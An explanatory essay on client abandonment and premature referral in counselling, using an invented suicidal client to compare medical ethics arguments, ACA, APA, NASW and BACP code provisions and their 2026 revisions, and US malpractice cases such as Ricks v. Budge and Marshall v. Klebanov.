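# Client abandonment and premature referral in counselling, and what a duty of non-abandonment would ask of AI

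## Why ending help can wrong a client

Client abandonment, in counselling and psychotherapy, is an inappropriate or arbitrary ending of professional help, or a failure to arrange needed cover, that puts the client at risk. Professional associations forbid it in their codes of ethics, but they also permit, and sometimes require, practitioners to end the work or refer a client elsewhere. Most of the difficulty is in telling a proper ending from an improper one. Doctors have argued about this for much longer than counsellors, and much of the reasoning comes from medicine. The question now also arises for AI systems that people use as companions or advisers, because a company can change or withdraw a system that people still rely on.

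In an invented case, a woman called Dana has seen a counsellor for eight weekly sessions about her divorce. At the end of the eighth, she says that she has been thinking about killing herself, which she has never told anyone before. The counsellor tells her that her case needs "a specialist", hands her a sheet with five names and telephone numbers, wishes her well, and does not see her again.

The counsellor has ended a professional helping relationship, which is called a termination. The word covers planned and unplanned endings and does not in itself imply blame. Some psychologists use it more narrowly. Barnett and Coffman (2015), in *Termination and Abandonment*, reserve it for endings that the practitioner handles in an ethically and clinically appropriate way. Handing over the sheet of names is a referral, which means directing a client to another practitioner or service. A referral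 need not end the relationship, since a counsellor can send a client to a psychiatrist for medication and still see her every week.

Dana did not get a transfer, which is a referral in which responsibility for the client passes to a named practitioner who has accepted it. None of the five people on the sheet has heard of her, and until one of them agrees to see her, no professional is responsible for her. The known facts look bad for the counsellor, but whether the counsellor also abandoned her depends on details the story leaves out, such as whether the counsellor asked how immediate the danger was or told her whom to call that night, and whether anyone checked that the people on the list take new clients.

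Dana could complain to more than one body. In the United States, the American Counseling Association and the American Psychological Association can expel members who break their ethics codes. State licensing boards, many of which build those codes into their own rules, can suspend or revoke a licence to practise. Courts can award damages for malpractice. The physicians who drafted the American Medical Association's (AMA) first *Code of Medical Ethics* in 1847 expected much less outside enforcement. They wrote that a doctor's obligations were deeper because "no tribunal other than his own conscience" would punish neglect.

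### Where the wrong comes from

Dana's danger alone does not explain why she has a complaint against this counsellor. No other counsellor in the city helped her that evening either, and she has no complaint against them.

The legal scholar George Fletcher draws the same contrast in *Prolonging Life*. His Dr. Brown has been the Smith family's doctor for several years and is treating young Tim Smith for pneumonia. One evening the family telephones to say that Tim is critical, but Brown chooses to stay at his bridge game. Fletcher holds that if Tim dies, Brown is liable both criminally and civilly, even though he merely failed to act. If a stranger had telephoned, Brown could have gone on playing. Philosophers call what Brown owes the Smiths a special obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) defines special obligations as those a person owes to only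 some people, such as those to whom he has made a promise or commitment.

The counsellor made a commitment of this kind by taking Dana on. Ludewigs, Narchi and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician*, describe how doctors do the same. A doctor has a general responsibility toward anybody who might need care. When a patient entrusts herself to a doctor and the doctor accepts, that responsibility becomes a specific obligation to her, even if nobody says "I promise".

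Ludewigs and colleagues take part of their account from the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, who thought that to trust someone is to put oneself in their hands, and that trust creates a usually unspoken demand. That demand can even conflict with what the trusting person says aloud. This fits counselling well, because even if Dana looked at the sheet of names and said "that's fine, thank you", she may have needed something else.

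The ending is also worse because it came directly after a disclosure she cannot take back. Clients whose therapy stops without a proper process may feel confused and anxious or blame themselves, according to earlier clinical writing that Barnett and Coffman cite. A client who concludes that the help stopped because she mentioned suicide has a reason to keep quiet next time.

Ending help can also wrong a client because she has come to depend on the counsellor. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that the more vulnerable someone is to a particular person's choices, the greater that person's special responsibility to protect them. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a teaching post, summarises this view. That evening Dana was more vulnerable to this counsellor's next decision than to anyone else's. The relationship had also narrowed her options. Eight weeks earlier she could have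 looked for someone who works with suicidal clients, but now she had spent the time and the fees, and she would have to begin her story again with a stranger when she was least fit to do it. LSU Law Center's *The Treating Specialist* argues similarly that a medical specialist who examines a patient before accepting her takes on a duty to continue, because the patient has spent more time and money to gain acceptance and relies on the specialist more.

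These grounds lead to different conclusions once good help is available elsewhere. If ending help wrongs Dana because Dana depends on the counsellor, then a counsellor who finds somebody better, and stays until that person has taken over, has done enough, since Dana can then depend on the new person. A promise is harder to transfer, so someone who has promised to sit with a friend through an illness does not keep the promise by sending a competent stranger. What the counsellor owes Dana beyond a good replacement therefore depends on what the counsellor undertook to do, a point physicians argued over in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1995.

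### Quill and Cassel, and Pellegrino's reply

Quill and Cassel (1995), in *Nonabandonment*, argued that not abandoning patients is one of a physician's central ethical obligations. They meant that the physician makes an open-ended commitment to care about the patient, and to look for solutions with them, for as long as the illness lasts.

Quill and Cassel base their case for non-abandonment partly on a criticism of method. Ethicists who work from general principles tend to examine one act at a time, such as stopping a treatment or granting a request, in isolation from what came before and after. But in a long illness, each decision leads to new choices that the patient must also face, and studying only the single act leaves out the question of who will still be there to help. Quill and Cassel consider that question central to medical ethics, because facing an uncertain future alone is very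 different from facing it with a knowledgeable partner who does not avoid hard decisions. They allow the depth of the commitment to vary with the doctor's and patient's personalities and values, their history together, and the clinical circumstances.

Dana's referral may be acceptable as a single act. Perhaps the counsellor had no training in suicide risk and was right to admit it. But suppose that by the following Tuesday two of the numbers have gone unanswered and a third practice has a four-month waiting list. Dana then has to decide alone what to do next.

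Research with dying patients lends the argument some support. Fred Hutch's *Continuity and closure* (2009) describes a study in which the oncologist Anthony Back and his colleagues interviewed 31 doctors in Washington State, 55 of their patients with advanced cancer or lung disease, 36 relatives and friends, and 25 nurses, repeatedly up to the death and into bereavement. Patients worried about losing contact with their doctors. One thought contact mattered even when the doctor could not make a patient better. The doctors felt they had left business unfinished, but most were not aware of having abandoned anyone. Such interviews cannot establish a duty, and dying patients who have come to rely on a doctor clearly differ from counselling clients. But the interviews do suggest that a practitioner's own sense of having behaved well is poor evidence of how the ending felt to the patient or client.

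The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino replied in the same journal the same year. He accepted the duty of nonabandonment but concluded that it was "a derivative obligation", as Wimberly (2019) quotes him in *Virtue ethics and the commitment to learn*. In his view, it follows from a more basic promise to act always in the patient's interest, which includes both technical competence and advocacy for the patient's well-being as the patient sees it. Pellegrino thought that doctors make this promise whether or not they put it into words. Olivieri (2018), in *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context*, explains that he based this on three features of medicine. Illness forces a sick person to expose weaknesses and intimacies to someone more powerful, doctors are stewards of medical knowledge rather than its owners, and they take an oath publicly professing their dedication to patients.

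The disagreement affects what Dana's counsellor should do. If staying is a basic obligation, leaving always counts against the counsellor, even when somebody else would help the client more. But if staying matters only because it serves the client, a counsellor who lacks the skills to help may have a duty to leave. Pellegrino himself thought a physician could withdraw, under certain conditions, if he found the patient's goals morally unacceptable. On Wimberly's reading, those conditions include pointing the patient toward other help.

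Pellegrino seems to have the stronger argument, at least for counselling. Counsellors hope their clients will eventually manage without them, and a commitment to stay for its own sake would work against that. But Quill and Cassel's point about time still holds, because Dana's interests include what happens next Tuesday.

### Too demanding and too vague

Nobody can keep an open-ended promise to everyone. In *Caring for terminally Ill patients*, an interview study of oncologists, one doctor recalls visiting dying patients in a hospice perhaps two or three times, but says that doing it for all of them "would burn me out". Similarly, a counsellor who never lets a client go soon has no room for new ones, so people on the waiting list wait longer for help.

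Danger also limits the duty to keep helping. *Virulent Epidemics and Scope of Healthcare Workers' Duty of Care* recalls 30 Ebola patients at Kikwit General Hospital who died alone after the staff and their own frightened relatives had left them. Excusing that seems monstrous, but the article points out that we expect a lifeguard to swim 50 metres to a drowning person, not two miles out into a school of man-eating sharks. The comparison is persuasive, but it does little to excuse Dana's counsellor, who faces a frightening conversation, some bad nights and possibly a complaint.

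Back's advice also makes the burden look lighter. He thinks a telephone call can do much to calm a patient's fear of abandonment, and he calls his own patients when they are too sick to come in. This is a good reply to the worry about burnout, but it limits the duty, because a doctor who can meet it by telephone has not promised to go on treating.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Quill and Cassel let the commitment vary with the doctor's values and personality, so a patient has little idea what to expect. People on opposite sides of a dispute can also each claim to be the one who does not abandon the patient. In 2017 the physician Thomas Strouse wrote that doctors who refuse even to refer patients for legal aid in dying, whatever the clinical context, are guilty of "a toxic form of patient abandonment". The oncologist Alva Weir answered, in The Hospitalist's *Toxic abandonment*,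 that a doctor who refers a patient for something harmful shares in the harm, and that the doctor's role is to care for the suffering patient. Weir cites Pellegrino, but on Wimberly's reading Pellegrino would have a doctor who withdraws help the patient look elsewhere.

The client's feelings can't settle whether abandonment occurred either, since a client may feel abandoned after a careful ending or feel little after a negligent one. In a 2019 reply to readers of his article, Barnett distinguished being abandoned from feeling abandoned. He found the feeling much more complicated because people bring such different needs and expectations to therapy.

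### Three things the duty might mean

"Do not abandon your client" can mean three different things: never leave, never leave without an alternative, or never leave for your own sake.

The professions do not require practitioners to stay with a client forever. Medicine came closest to requiring this in 1847. *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) recounts that the AMA's first code barred physicians from abandoning a patient because the case was incurable, since they could still relieve pain and comfort the family. Even then, the code ruled out only one reason for leaving. Barnett and Coffman write that psychologists today have no duty to treat a client indefinitely and do not need the client's permission to stop. The ethicist John Banja goes further in *Act ethically when ending patient-physician relationship* (2012), where he writes that physicians can end the relationship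 when they can no longer help, and that many people would say they should, as long as they do not abandon the patient in doing so.

The professions do accept the claim "never leave without an alternative". It entered the AMA's code in 1912, together with the physician's freedom to choose patients. A doctor who had taken a case could withdraw only after giving the patient enough notice to find someone else. The current version, in the AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022), adds that the physician must help to transfer care "when appropriate". Counselling and psychology associations take a broadly similar position. But "alternative" is ambiguous. It might mean a fair chance to look for someone else, or a person who has agreed to take over. Dana's sheet of names gives her only a chance to look. MDedge's *Terminating doctor patient relationship* warns that even in malpractice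 law, "merely making a referral may not be enough".

The idea that a practitioner should never leave for their own sake may be the oldest of these. Lagay suggests that the Hippocratic ban on abandonment was perhaps necessary because doctors avoided hopeless cases to protect their reputations as healers, and the drafters of the 1847 code placed the duty far above "all pecuniary consideration". *Case and Commentary* (2001) describes a modern version of the temptation. Dr. Davis's pregnant patient, Ms. Evans, has entered an alcohol treatment programme but slipped back into heavy drinking. He is frustrated with her and worried about the birth. He also thinks he already has too many high-risk patients and wants to reduce his exposure to liability, so he decides to refer her to Dr. Green, a younger, less busy colleague.

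Dr. Green might look after Ms. Evans very well, so even a selfish referral can leave a patient better off. This makes it hard to judge an ending by its motive, because a well-meant referral can still leave the patient with nobody.

The professions accept this last claim only in part. Barnett and Coffman treat the therapist as a fiduciary, someone who accepts another person's trust and agrees to act only in that person's interest. Ludewigs and colleagues quote a slightly softer formula for doctors, which says self-interest must always come second but still leaves some room for it. Therapists retire and take leave, and they may stop at once if a client threatens them. The AMA's opinion on withdrawal requires physicians to give notice and help with transfer, but it has no test of their reasons for leaving. A practitioner can therefore satisfy the rule on leaving while betraying the client's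 trust. Dana's counsellor may have said that she needed a specialist out of an honest judgement about skill or out of fear of what would follow if Dana died, and Dana would have received the same sheet of names either way.

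## What the professional codes say about ending and referring

If Dana complained to her counsellor's professional association, its ethics committee would start from the *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* (American Counseling Association, 2014). The ACA uses the code's standards to process complaints, though a breach does not by itself make a counsellor liable in court. The rules on ending and referring fill less than a page. A counsellor who is thinking of stopping can read them as a procedure, though the ACA did not write them as one.

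### The ACA's rules in order

Under the code, counsellors must not start or continue work with a client they lack the competence to help. Competence comes from education, training, credentials and supervised experience. Counsellors may move into a new specialty after suitable training and supervision, as long as they protect people from harm while they learn. So Dana's counsellor can't settle the question of competence just by pointing out that no earlier client was suicidal. But the competence clause doesn't require counsellors to try anything before giving up. That leaves room for premature referral, which is a referral made before the counsellor has tried consultation, supervision or training that could have let the work continue.

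A counsellor who does lack the skill to help a client must know "culturally and clinically appropriate referral resources" and suggest them. If Dana's counsellor copied the five names from an online directory, the counsellor knew nothing useful about them and did not meet this requirement. If the client declines the referrals, the counsellor must end the counselling.

Other grounds for ending are unrelated to the counsellor's skill. Counsellors must end the work once it is reasonably apparent that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They may end it if the client, or someone the client has a relationship with, puts them in danger, or if the client does not pay the agreed fees. They must not refer a client solely because of their own values, a rule that grew out of a dispute about religious objections to counselling gay clients.

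None of these grounds fits Dana, who needs help more than she did the week before. But the list can't be complete, because it leaves out the counsellor's retirement, which another part of the code requires counsellors to plan for. So an ending for an unlisted reason is not automatically a breach, and a committee would have to look at how the counsellor handled it.

Pretermination counselling is a discussion with the client, before the work ends, about why it is ending and what help comes next. The ACA sets no minimum length, so it might take ten minutes or several sessions. *Client Termination*, from the insurer The Trust, advises practitioners to document the plan, the discussions and any referrals, and to keep a copy of the summary they give the client. It adds that some clients won't take part. Dana wasn't offered the discussion. She got one sentence about needing a specialist, which is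 probably the clearest breach in her case.

Counsellors who transfer or refer a client must also make sure that the "appropriate clinical and administrative processes" are completed, and keep communication open with both the client and the other practitioner. They must not abandon or neglect clients, and must help arrange continued treatment, when necessary, during holidays and illness and after termination. Dana's counsellor therefore still had this duty after wishing her well. The code also requires counsellors to have a plan for passing clients and records to an identified colleague or records custodian if they die, become incapacitated or retire.

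### The 2026 revision

The American Counseling Association (ACA) began reviewing its code in 2023. NBCC (2026), the national board that certifies American counsellors, reported in January that the association wanted a shorter code and separate guidelines that it could update more often. The draft *ACA Code of Ethics*, released for comment in the spring, repeats the existing rules on competence, grounds for ending, transfer and abandonment almost word for word under new numbers. Bret Hendricks, one of the 14 members of the task force that wrote the draft, told the podcast host Kate Walker in *ACA Code of Ethics 2026 Updates With Dr. Bret Hendricks* that much of the section on the counselling relationship had stayed the same because it was not broken.

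The draft changes the values clause slightly. Counsellors would have to respect "the clients' goals", rather than the diversity of clients as in the 2014 text, and seek supervision as well as training. The draft also strengthens the rules on planning for sudden interruptions. Counsellors would have to explain their emergency plans to clients when obtaining consent, and make a "professional will", a legal document that sets out who looks after clients and records if the counsellor dies or can no longer work.

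Under the draft's glossary, which is also part of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, an inappropriate or arbitrary ending is abandonment only if it also puts the client at risk. A counsellor who drops a thriving client on a whim has behaved badly but may not have abandoned anyone. Ending carefully with a fragile client is not abandonment either, even if things later go wrong. Dana was plainly at risk, so her complaint would depend on whether the ending was inappropriate, a term the definition does not explain. A committee would have to check which of the steps above the counsellor skipped.

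The ACA does not seem to have adopted the new code yet. It planned to put the final text to its governing board in autumn 2026. The association took the draft down while the task force worked through the comments, and promised on its *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) page that publication would follow in the autumn. In late November its *Press Release* (2026) page still had no announcement of a new code. Counsellors should therefore treat the 2014 code as binding, and the final text may differ from the draft.

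The guidelines may matter more than the code. Hendricks said that each provision would link to one or more guidelines explaining the provision's purpose and how to follow it well. If the ACA writes one for the abandonment clause, it could settle questions the clause has left open since 2014.

### How psychologists lost an express ban

Psychologists used to have a blunter rule in the American Psychological Association's (APA) 1992 *Ethics Code*: "Psychologists do not abandon patients or clients." The same standard required them to take certain steps before ending the relationship for any reason, unless the client's conduct made this impossible. They had to discuss the client's views and needs, provide pretermination counselling, suggest other providers as appropriate, and take reasonable steps to help transfer responsibility to another provider "if the patient or client needs one immediately".

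The APA dropped its ban on abandoning clients in 2002. The code now in force is the 2002 text with amendments from 2010 and 2016, which dealt with torture and with conflicts between ethics and law or employers' demands, so the present standard on ending therapy must date from 2002. Psychologists still have to stop when the client no longer needs therapy, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed, and they may stop when the client or someone connected with the client threatens or endangers them. Before ending therapy, they must provide pretermination counselling and suggest alternative providers "as appropriate". The standard no longer mentions abandonment or helping with an urgent transfer.

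Removing the ban itself may not have harmed clients much. It didn't define abandonment, so it gave psychologists very little guidance, and the more specific duties mostly survived. The sentence about urgent transfers was more useful. It describes Dana's situation almost exactly, and a psychologist bound by it would have had to take some step that evening towards finding her a new provider.

In December 2024, the American Psychological Association published a draft of its new code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024). Its standard on ending services would allow psychologists to stop "before it is indicated" as long as they first provide the client with consultation or referrals. They would not have to provide these if the client's own actions prevented it.

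There is a fair case for this. Psychologists change jobs, move house and close their practices, but the current APA code does not list any of these as a reason for ending therapy. On this view, the APA is only writing down what everyone already accepts and adding a condition.

The condition requires little. The code in force requires pretermination counselling before any ending unless the client or whoever is paying for the therapy makes it impossible. The draft's standard on ending does not mention such counselling. It instead requires consultation or referrals, not necessarily both, and only for early endings. A psychologist who handed Dana the sheet of five names and then said goodbye would arguably have complied, since the names are referrals and were given before the ending. The draft's general standard on avoiding harm might still cover the case, but it would be strange if the specific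 rule on endings allowed it.

The draft makes two smaller changes in the same direction. The current code requires psychologists to end therapy when it is reasonably clear that it is harming the client, while the draft would require this when it is reasonably clear that the client "may be harmed". Most therapy that deals with painful subjects might harm someone, so a nervous psychologist could read the new wording as an instruction to end therapy early. The current code also requires psychologists who take a job to make reasonable efforts to settle in advance who will be responsible for clients when the job ends, with "paramount consideration" for the clients' welfare. The draft's standard on interruptions covers holidays, illness, death, relocation and retirement, but it has no such requirement for psychologists taking a job.

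None of this is settled. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) relayed an update from the APA's task force, which had received more than 2,650 comments, including submissions from 66 groups, and expected to finish reviewing them in late 2025 or early 2026 before releasing a second draft. That draft does not seem to have appeared. The August 2026 convention programme in the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the revision and mentions only the comment period that ended in March 2025.

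### Social workers and British counsellors

In the United States, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) has kept the word "abandon" in its *Code of Ethics*, which requires members to take reasonable steps to avoid abandoning clients who still need services. They should withdraw abruptly only in unusual circumstances, after weighing all the factors, and should try to limit any harm. When they expect to end or interrupt a service, they must tell clients promptly and seek a transfer, a referral or continued service that fits the clients' needs and preferences. The NASW also forbids social workers to end services in order to start a social, financial or sexual relationship with a client.

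Members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) work from a different kind of document, a framework that the ethicist Tim Bond, in an interview for Counselling Tutor's *Special Edition*, described as "not a strict code or set of rules" and compared to scaffolding. The "Breaks and endings" section of BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2018* (2018) commits practitioners to tell clients at the outset about any fixed limit on sessions, to let them know well in advance that an ending is coming, and to be sensitive to what clients expect and fear as it approaches. Practitioners also commit to give as much notice as possible of planned breaks and to appoint someone, usually a trusted colleague, to contact clients if the practitioner dies or becomes too ill to do so.

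Dana could quote less from this framework in a complaint, because it has no list of permitted grounds. Yet the British commitment to give notice well in advance would have protected her better than most of the American clauses, because her counsellor gave her no notice. BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) replaced the 2018 version on 1 November. BACP's *Analysis of second consultation data informing the 2026 Ethical Framework* reports that people consulted about the new version suggested extra resources on several everyday matters, including endings, which suggests that practitioners who work under broad principles still want detail.

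| Rules on ending | Forbid abandonment by name? | May leave if threatened? | May leave if unpaid? | What the client should get first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counsellors, 2014 (2026 draft nearly identical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pretermination counselling; names of other providers when necessary |
| US psychologists, 1992 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Discussion of needs, pretermination counselling, suggested providers, help with an urgent transfer |
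| US psychologists, in force | No | Yes | Not stated | Pretermination counselling; suggested providers |
| US psychologists, 2024 draft | No | Yes | Not stated, but an early ending needs no particular reason | Consultation or referrals, if the ending is early |
| US social workers | Yes, as "reasonable steps" to avoid it | Not stated | Yes, with conditions | Prompt notice; efforts towards transfer, referral or continued service |
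| UK counsellors, 2018 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Notice well in advance |

### When the client declines the referral

The ACA's competence clause ends with the instruction that if clients decline the suggested referrals, "counselors discontinue the relationship." The clause has no exceptions, and the 2026 draft keeps the wording.

Suppose the only counsellor within a hundred miles has been treating a farmer called Ray for depression. After some months, he describes rituals of checking and washing that take up three hours of his day. The counsellor recognises obsessive-compulsive disorder, which she has never treated. She suggests a clinic four hours away and a therapist who works by video. Ray declines both because he can't leave his animals for a day each week and his internet connection drops every few minutes. Read literally, the clause requires the counsellor to stop seeing him,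 which leaves him with nobody to treat either condition.

The clause has a sensible purpose. Without it, a client could make an unqualified counsellor carry on by refusing to go elsewhere, and a counsellor who needed the fees could use the client's wishes as an excuse to continue. Bad treatment can be worse than none, and a client who has grown fond of a counsellor is poorly placed to judge whether the counsellor knows enough.

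But this reasoning assumes that the client has turned down a referral he could have used, and Ray hasn't. The ACA requires referral resources to be appropriate, and a clinic he cannot reach is arguably not appropriate for him, in which case he never declined a proper referral. His counsellor is also still competent to treat his depression, so she does not entirely lack the competence to help him. And she could begin training to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder under a remote supervisor, which the ACA's rules on new specialties allow. On these readings, the code allows her to keep seeing Ray.

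They seem right, but they take work, and a counsellor who is afraid of a complaint may prefer the plain words. The APA's current code explicitly lets psychologists with closely related training treat people who have no suitable service available, provided they make a reasonable effort to gain the competence they lack. The ACA could easily have added a similar sentence to its code. Without one, its clause works badly where Ray lives, though it works well in a city with forty therapists.

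### When the practitioner is threatened or unpaid

Almost everyone would accept that a counsellor can stop seeing a violent client, but the case is harder when someone else makes the threat. Suppose a client, Dana, is getting divorced, and her furious husband starts waiting outside the counsellor's office and says he knows where the counsellor lives. The ACA and APA codes both let the counsellor stop seeing Dana, because they cover threats from people with whom the client has a relationship. Yet Dana has done nothing wrong, and she may be in more danger from her husband than the counsellor is.

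A practitioner who is permitted to leave still has duties to Dana when ending the therapy. The ACA's requirement of pretermination counselling comes directly after its permission to leave and has no exception for danger. The APA excuses psychologists from it only where the client, or whoever is paying for the therapy, makes it impossible. That exception doesn't cover threats from a husband who isn't paying, so the psychologist should still talk to Dana, by telephone if necessary, and suggest other providers. The 2024 draft would change this. It extends the permission to harassment and to threats from communities or organisations, which is understandable when strangers online can hound a therapist, but it doesn't require psychologists to consult or refer before leaving on those grounds.

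Unpaid fees are a different matter, because they are rarely an emergency for the practitioner but may be one for the client. Suppose Dana had lost her job and owed for three sessions on the evening she spoke about suicide. The ACA's permission to leave over non-payment doesn't distinguish between clients who won't pay and clients who can't, or between a client who is doing well and one who is suicidal. The ACA's rules on fees say only that a counsellor "may" lower a fee that causes hardship, or help the client find a comparable, affordable service. Dana would have to rely on the general ban on abandonment for protection.

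The NASW's code has the better rule on non-payment. A social worker may stop services only after making the financial terms clear, discussing the consequences with the client, and establishing that the client is not an imminent danger to herself or anyone else. Dana's counsellor would not meet the last condition. The APA has no clause on leaving a client over unpaid fees, although its 2024 draft treats a client's inability to pay as an interruption that psychologists should make reasonable efforts to plan for.

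### How much effort, and whether a list will do

None of these codes specifies how many names a practitioner should give, whether the practitioner must check that the people on the list have room, or how long a wait is acceptable. They use mild verbs such as "suggest" and "recommend", qualified by phrases like "when necessary" and "as appropriate". In *Key Issues and Recommendations for Ethical and Effective Endings in Psychotherapy*, Barnett, Knapp and colleagues (2024) accept that the APA's code gives some guidance but add that psychologists may still run into difficulties.

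The APA defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. This is fair to practitioners, who shouldn't have to meet a standard that nobody else meets. But it also makes the duty depend on what psychologists usually do. If most psychologists in a town only hand clients a referral list, that counts as a reasonable effort there, however many clients never reach anyone.

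Sometimes a list of other providers is clearly enough. *California Psychology Ebook Continuing Education*, a training text from Elite Learning, describes Jane, whom a Dr. Smith is treating for panic attacks. She volunteers for a committee without realising that he sits on it. They discuss the options, including her joining a different committee, and agree to end the therapy because she has nearly reached her goal and feels able to handle any panic that returns. He gives her contact details for three qualified providers in case she needs them. Dana was given five names, but Jane had helped decide on the ending and could manage without calling anyone.

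The ACA's wording can be read to mean that Dana's list fell short. Counsellors who refer a client must keep communication open with the practitioner who receives the referral, and Dana's counsellor could hardly do that with five people who had never heard of Dana. The counsellor might answer that recommending some providers asks less of a counsellor than referring a client to one of them, and that the clause on ending requires only a recommendation. The ACA has not explained how to choose between these readings, and the glossary of its 2026 draft does not define referral, transfer or termination.

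The most sensible reading treats "when necessary" as the key phrase, because what a client needs depends on how long she can safely go without help and whether she is able to look for it. A list is enough for someone like Jane, but not for someone who has just said she is thinking of suicide. In that case, the counsellor should at least find out who can see her and how soon. The APA's old test, whether the client needs another provider immediately, expressed this briefly, and it is a pity the association dropped it.

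The codes contain even less about why a practitioner leaves. They rule out only a few motives. Psychologists may not end therapy to get round the ban on sexual relationships with a client's close relatives, and counsellors may not refer someone solely because of their own values. The 1992 code for psychologists also required them to base referrals "principally on the best interests" of the client, but the current code has no such sentence. A counsellor who sent Dana away for fear of a lawsuit would have broken none of the specific rules about motive, and a committee would have to rely on the general duty to promote her welfare.

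## When the law treats an ending as abandonment

Dana could also sue. Abandonment is a form of malpractice. To win, she would have to prove that she had a professional relationship with the counsellor, that the counsellor ended it while she still needed care, that she got neither reasonable notice nor an adequate alternative, and that this harmed her. *Psychiatric Abandonment?*, a guide from PRMS, which insures psychiatrists, adds that a patient who merely feels abandoned has no claim.

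Unlike an ethics complaint, a lawsuit requires proof of harm. Suppose Dana telephones her sister that night, the sister drives over, and the second person on the list sees Dana on Monday. The counsellor has behaved just as badly, but Dana probably has no case. *Psychiatric Abandonment*, a 2001 Psychiatric Times article on avoiding such suits, warns that a court must find substantial physical or emotional harm, not just hurt feelings. An ethics committee could still discipline the counsellor for putting her at risk.

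### The barbed wire case

Counselling took these rules from medicine. In a leading Utah case, a man named Ricks caught his finger on barbed wire, and his hand became infected. Dr. S. M. Budge treated him in hospital for four days. Ricks then went home against Budge's advice, with instructions to come back at once if the finger got worse. It got worse, and two days later Budge and a partner examined the hand, decided that it needed immediate surgery, and sent him back to the hospital. There, by Ricks's account, Budge refused to touch him until he paid an old bill. Ricks walked a few blocks to another hospital, where a surgeon operated, but he lost the finger about two weeks later.

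The trial judge in *Ricks v. Budge* threw the case out, but the Utah Supreme Court sent the abandonment claim back for a new trial. Justice Hanson (1937) wrote that a doctor who takes on a case must keep attending to it as long as it needs attention, unless an agreement limits the service. That duty ends when the need ends, when the patient dismisses the doctor, or when the doctor withdraws after giving the patient enough notice to find someone else. Budge was free to stop treating people who owed him money, but he could not withdraw just before a patient's surgery.

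The judges disagreed about nearly everything else. One thought that Ricks had ended the relationship himself by going home, but that a jury could find the doctors had resumed it when they examined his hand and sent him to their hospital. A dissenting judge saw no new agreement and no harm, since the second surgeon did the same operation only an hour or two later. That is a fair point about the finger, but Ricks spent that time in pain, not knowing whether he would live, and the majority thought a jury should decide what that was worth. The court did not itself find Budge liable.

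### Abandonment with an appointment in the diary

In January 2000, New Jersey psychiatrist Vladimir Klebanov saw Ellen Marshall, a 36-year-old mother of two who had suicidal thoughts and had tried to kill herself twice. He diagnosed severe recurrent depression, adjusted her medication, and decided he needed to see her every week. She returned a week later but did not see him. Her husband said the receptionist had turned her away because she had no cheque and the office could not take her credit card. Klebanov said the receptionist had asked her to wait, and that she had chosen to leave until her insurance came through. They rebooked for 4 February, but she killed herself on 2 February.

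A New Jersey statute protected mental health practitioners from liability for a patient's suicide unless the threat had been imminent, and Klebanov argued that nobody had thought his patient's suicide was imminent. Judge Lefelt (2005) rejected this argument on the first appeal, in *Craig S. Marshall v. Vladimir Klebanov, M.D*. He reasoned that Klebanov might have noticed the danger becoming imminent if he had seen the patient weekly, so he could not rely on an ignorance that his own absence may have caused. A dissenting judge replied that a high risk is not an imminent one, and that the legislature had chosen the stricter word. The state's highest court sided with the majority in *Marshall v. Klebanov*, where Justice Zazzali (2006) held that the statute does not protect a practitioner who abandons a seriously depressed patient and fails to treat her to accepted standards. The ruling did not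 decide whether Klebanov was liable, only that a jury could hear the claim. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division (2025) followed the same reading of the statute in *S.V. v. RWJ Barnabas Health, Inc*, but ruled for the defendants on other grounds.

Klebanov never told Marshall that he was ending treatment. Her husband's expert witness still said Klebanov had abandoned her, even on Klebanov's version of events, because after the missed session he only booked another one three weeks later. The expert said Klebanov could have telephoned her, contacted her family, asked the local screening centre to send someone to her home, or arranged for an emergency room to see her. If a jury can accept that view, a practitioner can abandon a client without ending the relationship. Barnett and Coffman similarly count being unreachable in a client's crisis as abandonment.

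Licensing authorities can act in cases much less serious than a death. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* mentions a patient who said a practitioner had continued to act as a therapist after the payments stopped. A court upheld discipline for unprofessional conduct because the practitioner had not referred the patient to another psychiatrist.

### Younggren and Gottlieb's distinction, and the odds of a claim

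In 2008, the psychologists Jeffrey Younggren and Michael Gottlieb tried to give colleagues a simpler way to think about this. Barnett and Coffman take their narrow sense of termination from Younggren and Gottlieb: an "ethically and clinically appropriate process" for ending the relationship. Under this definition, abandonment occurs when the relationship ends without that process.

Their definition focuses on how a practitioner leaves rather than whether they may. This is useful to a nervous therapist, who can follow a process but can't know in advance whether a client will come to harm. The definition is also broader than the legal test, since an ending that skips the process is abandonment even if the client is fine afterwards. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which people can interpret differently.

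Good figures on how often abandonment claims succeed are hard to find. In *Q&A about Patient Abandonment or Wrongful Termination* (Younggren and Schoener, 2012), Gary Schoener, a psychologist who had worked on a number of litigated cases, could recall one that the practitioner lost. A retiring psychiatrist had given all his patients referrals, but he admitted that one very withdrawn man, whom he had treated for many years, probably needed more than that, and the jury agreed. Schoener did not count even this as abandonment, because the psychiatrist's fault was doing too little at the end. It probably would count under Younggren and Gottlieb's definition, so any tally depends partly on how abandonment is defined.

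A claim that succeeds at trial can also be overturned on appeal. Myron Liptzin, a psychiatrist at a student health centre in North Carolina, saw Wendell Williamson six times before retiring, and told him he would need to see another psychiatrist on the staff. Eight months later Williamson, who had stopped taking his medicine, shot and killed two students. He sued Liptzin and won, partly because Liptzin had not referred him to a particular therapist or made sure he had an appointment. An appeal court unanimously overturned the verdict in December 2000.

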